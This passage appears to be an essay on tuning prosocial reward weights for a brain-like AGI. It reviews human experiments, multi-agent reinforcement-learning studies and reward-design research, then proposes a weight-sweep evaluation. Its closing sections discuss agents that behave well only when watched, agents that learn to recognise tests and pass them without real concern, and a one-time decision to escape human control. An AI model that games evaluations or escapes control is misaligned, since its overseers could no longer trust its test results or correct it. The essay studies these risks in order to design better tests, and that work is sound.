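Suppose, using invented values, that a person's k is 20 pence per shock for herself and 30 pence per shock for a stranger. If offered £5 for 20 more shocks, she would take them herself, because avoiding them is worth £4 to her. She would refuse the same offer if the stranger were to receive the shocks, because preventing that is worth £6 to her.

People seem to give extra weight to a stranger's pain, but not to the stranger's welfare as a whole. If they weighed a stranger's welfare one and a half times as heavily as their own, they would accept shocks more readily to earn money for a stranger than for themselves. Volz, Welborn and Gobel (2017) tested such trades in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*. They replicated the extra concern about harming others, but people were much less generous when they had to take the pain for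 someone else's profit. Volz and colleagues call the overall pattern "egoistically biased altruism".

So no single weight on other people's welfare reproduces both results. A more natural reading is that people especially dislike hurting someone for their own gain, separately from how much they value that person's happiness. In Byrnes's terms, part of this dislike would be a non-consequentialist desire, which Approval Reward might supply. A designer who copied the 1.5 into a robot's Sympathy Reward would be using the wrong quantity, because the robot would care a great deal about strangers' pleasure and might still lack the dislike that produced the number.

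The amounts also depend on how the researchers ask. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version with imaginary shocks, in which people chose the less painful, less profitable option in 46 percent of trials when a stranger would suffer and in 37 percent when they would suffer themselves. As in the laboratory, people gave up money more often to spare a stranger than to spare themselves, but on most trials they still chose the more profitable option. *What we say and what we do* compared real and imaginary versions of such a choice, on the expectation that real gains would make people more selfish. In *Moral Chivalry*, 57 adults faced 20 real decisions, each about how much of £1 to give up to protect another person from a shock. The experimenters multiplied whatever was left at the end by up to ten, so the volunteers could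 take home up to £200.

The measured prices apply to choices involving a few shocks and a few pounds. No participant had to choose between a stranger's pain and their life's work, or could hurt a million people with one decision.

### Artificial agents with a social signal

In simulations, experimenters can set the strength of the prosocial signal directly, as Edward Hughes and colleagues did in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Five agents gather apples in a small grid world. In one game, apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, which earns no reward. In another, apples grow back slowly if the agents strip the trees. Purely selfish agents do badly in both games.

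Hughes and colleagues changed each agent's reward to:

own reward − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far it is ahead of others)

Both gaps are averages over the other agents. The weight α works like envy and β like guilt. Guilty agents helped keep the river clean, while envious agents helped protect the orchard by punishing greedy neighbours, temporarily knocking them out of the game. The right sign and size of a social drive therefore depended on the game. Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to faster learning, because inequality changes an agent's reward at once, while damage to the orchard shows up much later.

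Suppose an agent with guilt of strength β divides a pile of apples once and is ahead of all four others. Giving one apple away loses it 1 unit and narrows its gap with the receiver by 2 and with each of the other three by 1, an average of 1.25 across the four. It therefore gives the apple when 1.25β is greater than 1, which means β must be above 0.8.

| Weight on guilt (β) | What an agent that is ahead does |
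|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Keeps its apples |
| Between 0.8 and 1 | Shares them, but would never waste one |
| Above 1 | Shares them, and would sooner destroy an apple than stay ahead |

Here there is a middle range of weights that works, as Byrnes's optimist hopes, but it shrinks as the group grows. Agents in a group of N start sharing at a weight of (N − 1)/N, so with 100 agents the range is 0.99 to 1. A weight that works among five agents can therefore fail among a hundred.

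*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (Kevin McKee and colleagues, 2020) borrows a measure from psychology called social value orientation. Each agent has a target angle that describes how it prefers rewards to be divided, and it loses reward in proportion to how far the actual division is from that target. An angle of 0 degrees is selfish, 45 degrees means equal shares, and 90 degrees means that everything goes to the others. A very altruistic target doesn't by itself make the others better off, because an agent aiming at 90 degrees hits its target if it earns nothing while the others earn almost nothing. Agents trained in mixed groups, with different targets, learned more general and effective behaviour than agents in uniform groups, so it may be a mistake to look for a single best setting for every agent.

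Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) tests something closer to Sympathy Reward. Its agents are rewarded for keeping bodily needs like hunger satisfied. Some agents could see a partner's internal state, while others had their own state coupled to the partner's, so that the partner's hunger made them worse off too. In three simple environments, agents helped only when their states were coupled. Seeing a partner's hunger was not enough, which agrees with Byrnes's example of the man queuing for ice cream.

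Yi Zeng's group in Beijing has built agents in which another agent's distress triggers a simulated dopamine signal. In its 2024 work, agents with higher empathy settings behaved more altruistically, including when helping conflicted with their own interests. Designers would want altruism to increase with the setting in this way, but a steady rise over the range tested doesn't rule out problems at higher settings.

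Short tests can also miss failures that appear later. In the BioBlue tests by Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, language models managed needs that had a target level, or several goals at once. They often began sensibly, but after many steps some started maximising one quantity without limit and neglecting the rest.

Designers can't get a weight for AGI from any of these experiments. The simulated worlds are tiny, and the agents never become much more capable than those they are supposed to care about. Most of the prosocial signals also come straight from the simulator, which has exact values for the other agent's apples or energy. These results therefore describe what a social drive can do when its measurements of others are perfect.

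### Why trial and error misleads

Designers would probably tune an alignment drive by trying several weights, as researchers already do with curiosity bonuses. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then tested the effects of this method using an agent with two bodily needs.

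The agent moves around a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid being hungry on as many steps as possible. The reward function has four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different sets of values for these four numbers and ranked the sets by how well the agents did. Then they changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the sets again. If the same rewards worked best whatever the setting, the two rankings would largely agree. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

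| What changed | Agreement between rankings (tau) |
|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another at the first setting, it has about a 53 or 54 percent chance of beating it at the second. Each score was an average over only 10 agents, so some of the disagreement must be noise. But Booth and colleagues retested the most extreme cases 1,000 times each, and the differences remained. One reward function gave agents at least four times as much time without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

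Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With the same reward function, agents trained with DDQN averaged 232,055 points over training, while agents trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, averaged 107. Of four algorithms, only two had the same best reward function, which was the plain score with no extra incentives.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could, with a $10 bonus for placing in the top ten. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert's discarded reward function averaged 138,092 with DDQN, while the submitted one averaged 1,031. Most of the reward values in the submitted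 function were 50 to 150 times larger than those in the discarded one. The size of the rewards alone can impair a learning algorithm, though not a perfect planner.

In addition, 53 percent submitted a reward function that, in some layouts, gave the most reward to behaviour they didn't want. One expert gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking is hungry but rarely thirsty, so it earns nearly 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that walks back and forth between food and water averages about 0.65 per step if they are 3 steps apart, but only about 0.4 if they are 9 steps apart, because it often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back. At the longer distance, the agent therefore earns more by staying by the water and going hungry.

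The interviews pointed to a possible reason: most of the experts (83 percent) rated how good each state was and turned the ratings into rewards, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. An alignment drive would have the same fault if it rated each moment with a person without accounting for how long the AI could make that moment last.

Booth and colleagues studied a single small world in which everyone knew the true goal and the computer could score it exactly. The experts were also in a hurry, and the researchers tested their rewards with standard algorithms, not the ones the experts had chosen. Real projects allow more time. But a weight tuned on a small, short-sighted agent would have to keep working despite changes in learning rate, planning horizon and probably algorithm before it reached an AGI, and the same kinds of change greatly altered the rankings in the study.

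### Personality as a natural experiment

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says his next project will probably be to compare the large literature on human personality with his theory of innate drives. He believes that much of personality comes from the same drives having different strengths in different people. If so, personality research contains evidence about how a stronger Sympathy Reward or a weaker Approval Reward affects people.

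Byrnes compares genes to an AGI's source code and an adult's character to the trained model. Adults differ in whether they are sincerely interested in the truth or tell people what they want to hear, and in whether they respect or override other people's preferences. A detailed theory of how genetic settings lead to these differences might show designers which settings to copy, but Byrnes says no such theory exists yet. He admits that culture matters too, and that he first took up the idea because it seemed fun.

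A commenter warned him that he might find nothing, since little research connects personality to genes or neuroscience. The commenter suspected that personality is built from simpler parts, which change so much in the brain that any one of them would be hard to identify.

Drive strength would be a poor explanation for how kind or honest people are if their immediate bodily reactions to others' feelings didn't predict those traits, or if children with similar early reactions often grew into very different adults because of chance or upbringing. The evidence from rats is mixed. Those that switched levers reacted more to their neighbour's shocks, as Byrnes would expect, but four earlier shocks, which weren't innate, also mattered a great deal.

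Even with a correct theory, designers might not know which number to change. Suppose one person has a sympathy weight of 2 and a gate that is open half of the time, and another has a weight of 1 and a gate that is always open. Both would do the same amount of good on average, and a questionnaire couldn't distinguish them. Experiments that change the situation could, and Darley and Batson ran one of this kind when they made seminarians late.

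Human variation also covers a limited range. Nobody has a weight of zero on hunger or an alignment drive unlike any found in animals, and personality tests come from people with roughly equal power. Few people have held far more power than others, and they didn't get it at random.

### A weight sweep worth running

A better experiment would train many artificial agents that differ only in their alignment weight, from a value too small to matter up to one that outweighs all the other drives, and measure the result. In the earlier example of the agent with the powerful drug, really helping was the best plan only for weights between 0.5 and 0.7, so a sweep that tripled the weight each time could miss that range. Covering weights from 0.001 to 1,000 in steps of 40 percent takes about 43 values, or 430 agents with ten random seeds for each value. Starting with big steps and filling in the gaps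 wherever neighbouring weights give different behaviour would save effort.

The developers could copy the pellet experiment and raise the stakes step by step, because a yes-or-no test of kindness gives little information about strength. They might offer the agent 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units of curiosity reward to do something that hurts a person, and record the offer at which it gives in. If that offer is close to what the weights imply, the agent's desires match its rewards. If the agent gives in at a much smaller offer, something went wrong in learning, and raising the weight may not help.

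The rat experiment also suggests two controls. One is a group of agents whose actions don't affect whether the person gets hurt, to check that the agent is responding to its own influence. The other is to offer the agent an ordinary reward for changing its habits, because if it can't change them at all, its failure to change them when they hurt a person isn't evidence of indifference.

Then the developers would repeat the measurements while changing one condition at a time.

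| Change | How to make it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More ability | Train longer, or give the agent better tools | New ways to please people without helping them |
| Longer horizon | Raise the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 | Small steady rewards outweigh a single penalty |
| More power | Let the agent control what people need | Concern that depended on needing people disappears |
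| No observer | Remove every sign that anyone will find out | Good behaviour turns out to be fear of exposure |

Developers should also test the changes in pairs, since the agent might resist a temptation when it is powerful but watched, and when it is weak and alone, yet give in when it is both powerful and alone. They should pick the weight using some of these conditions and keep others back for a final check. Otherwise they would be tuning the weight to the test conditions, as Booth and colleagues' experts tuned to one algorithm. The experiment could also compare ways of combining the drives, such as a simple weighted sum, a floor or a strict ranking.

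It would be useful to map which weights work under which conditions. If the same broad range of weights worked throughout, Byrnes's optimist would have some support. If the range shifted or disappeared as the AI's ability increased, a single fixed weight would be a poor plan, and designers could estimate from the speed of the change how much warning to expect.

Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If an unobserved agent does something seriously harmful in one decision out of 1,000, then 1,000 trials have a 37 percent chance of missing it. It takes about 3,000 trials to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

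### What a sweep cannot show

The condition with no observer is the hardest to stage, because the experimenter is always observing. A simple agent won't know that, but a capable one might learn to recognise tests, just as Byrnes expects it to recognise traps. Suppose that, of 100 agents, 10 really care about people, 10 only recognise tests, and the other 80 fail. We couldn't tell the two groups that pass apart by their scores. More training for ability would probably increase the number that recognise tests, so the results might look better as the real situation got worse. Developers would need to examine the agent's learned concepts as well as its actions.

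No one can safely test how an agent would act with complete power, either. Control of a simulated town is a reasonable substitute for control of a real one if the agent treats the two alike, but whether it does is part of what the test was meant to establish. The decision Byrnes and his critics worry about most, whether to escape human control, may come only once in an agent's life. Measurements of how much it takes to tempt the agent in thousands of small cases are evidence about that decision only if the agent sees it as similar to them.

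Finally, tests would only show how the agent behaves at the time. A brain-like agent keeps learning, and the overtrained rats show that even practice at a harmless task can change how much another's pain affects an animal's choices. If a weight passes every test in the first year, developers would still need to test it again in the second, when the agent may know much more about the tests.
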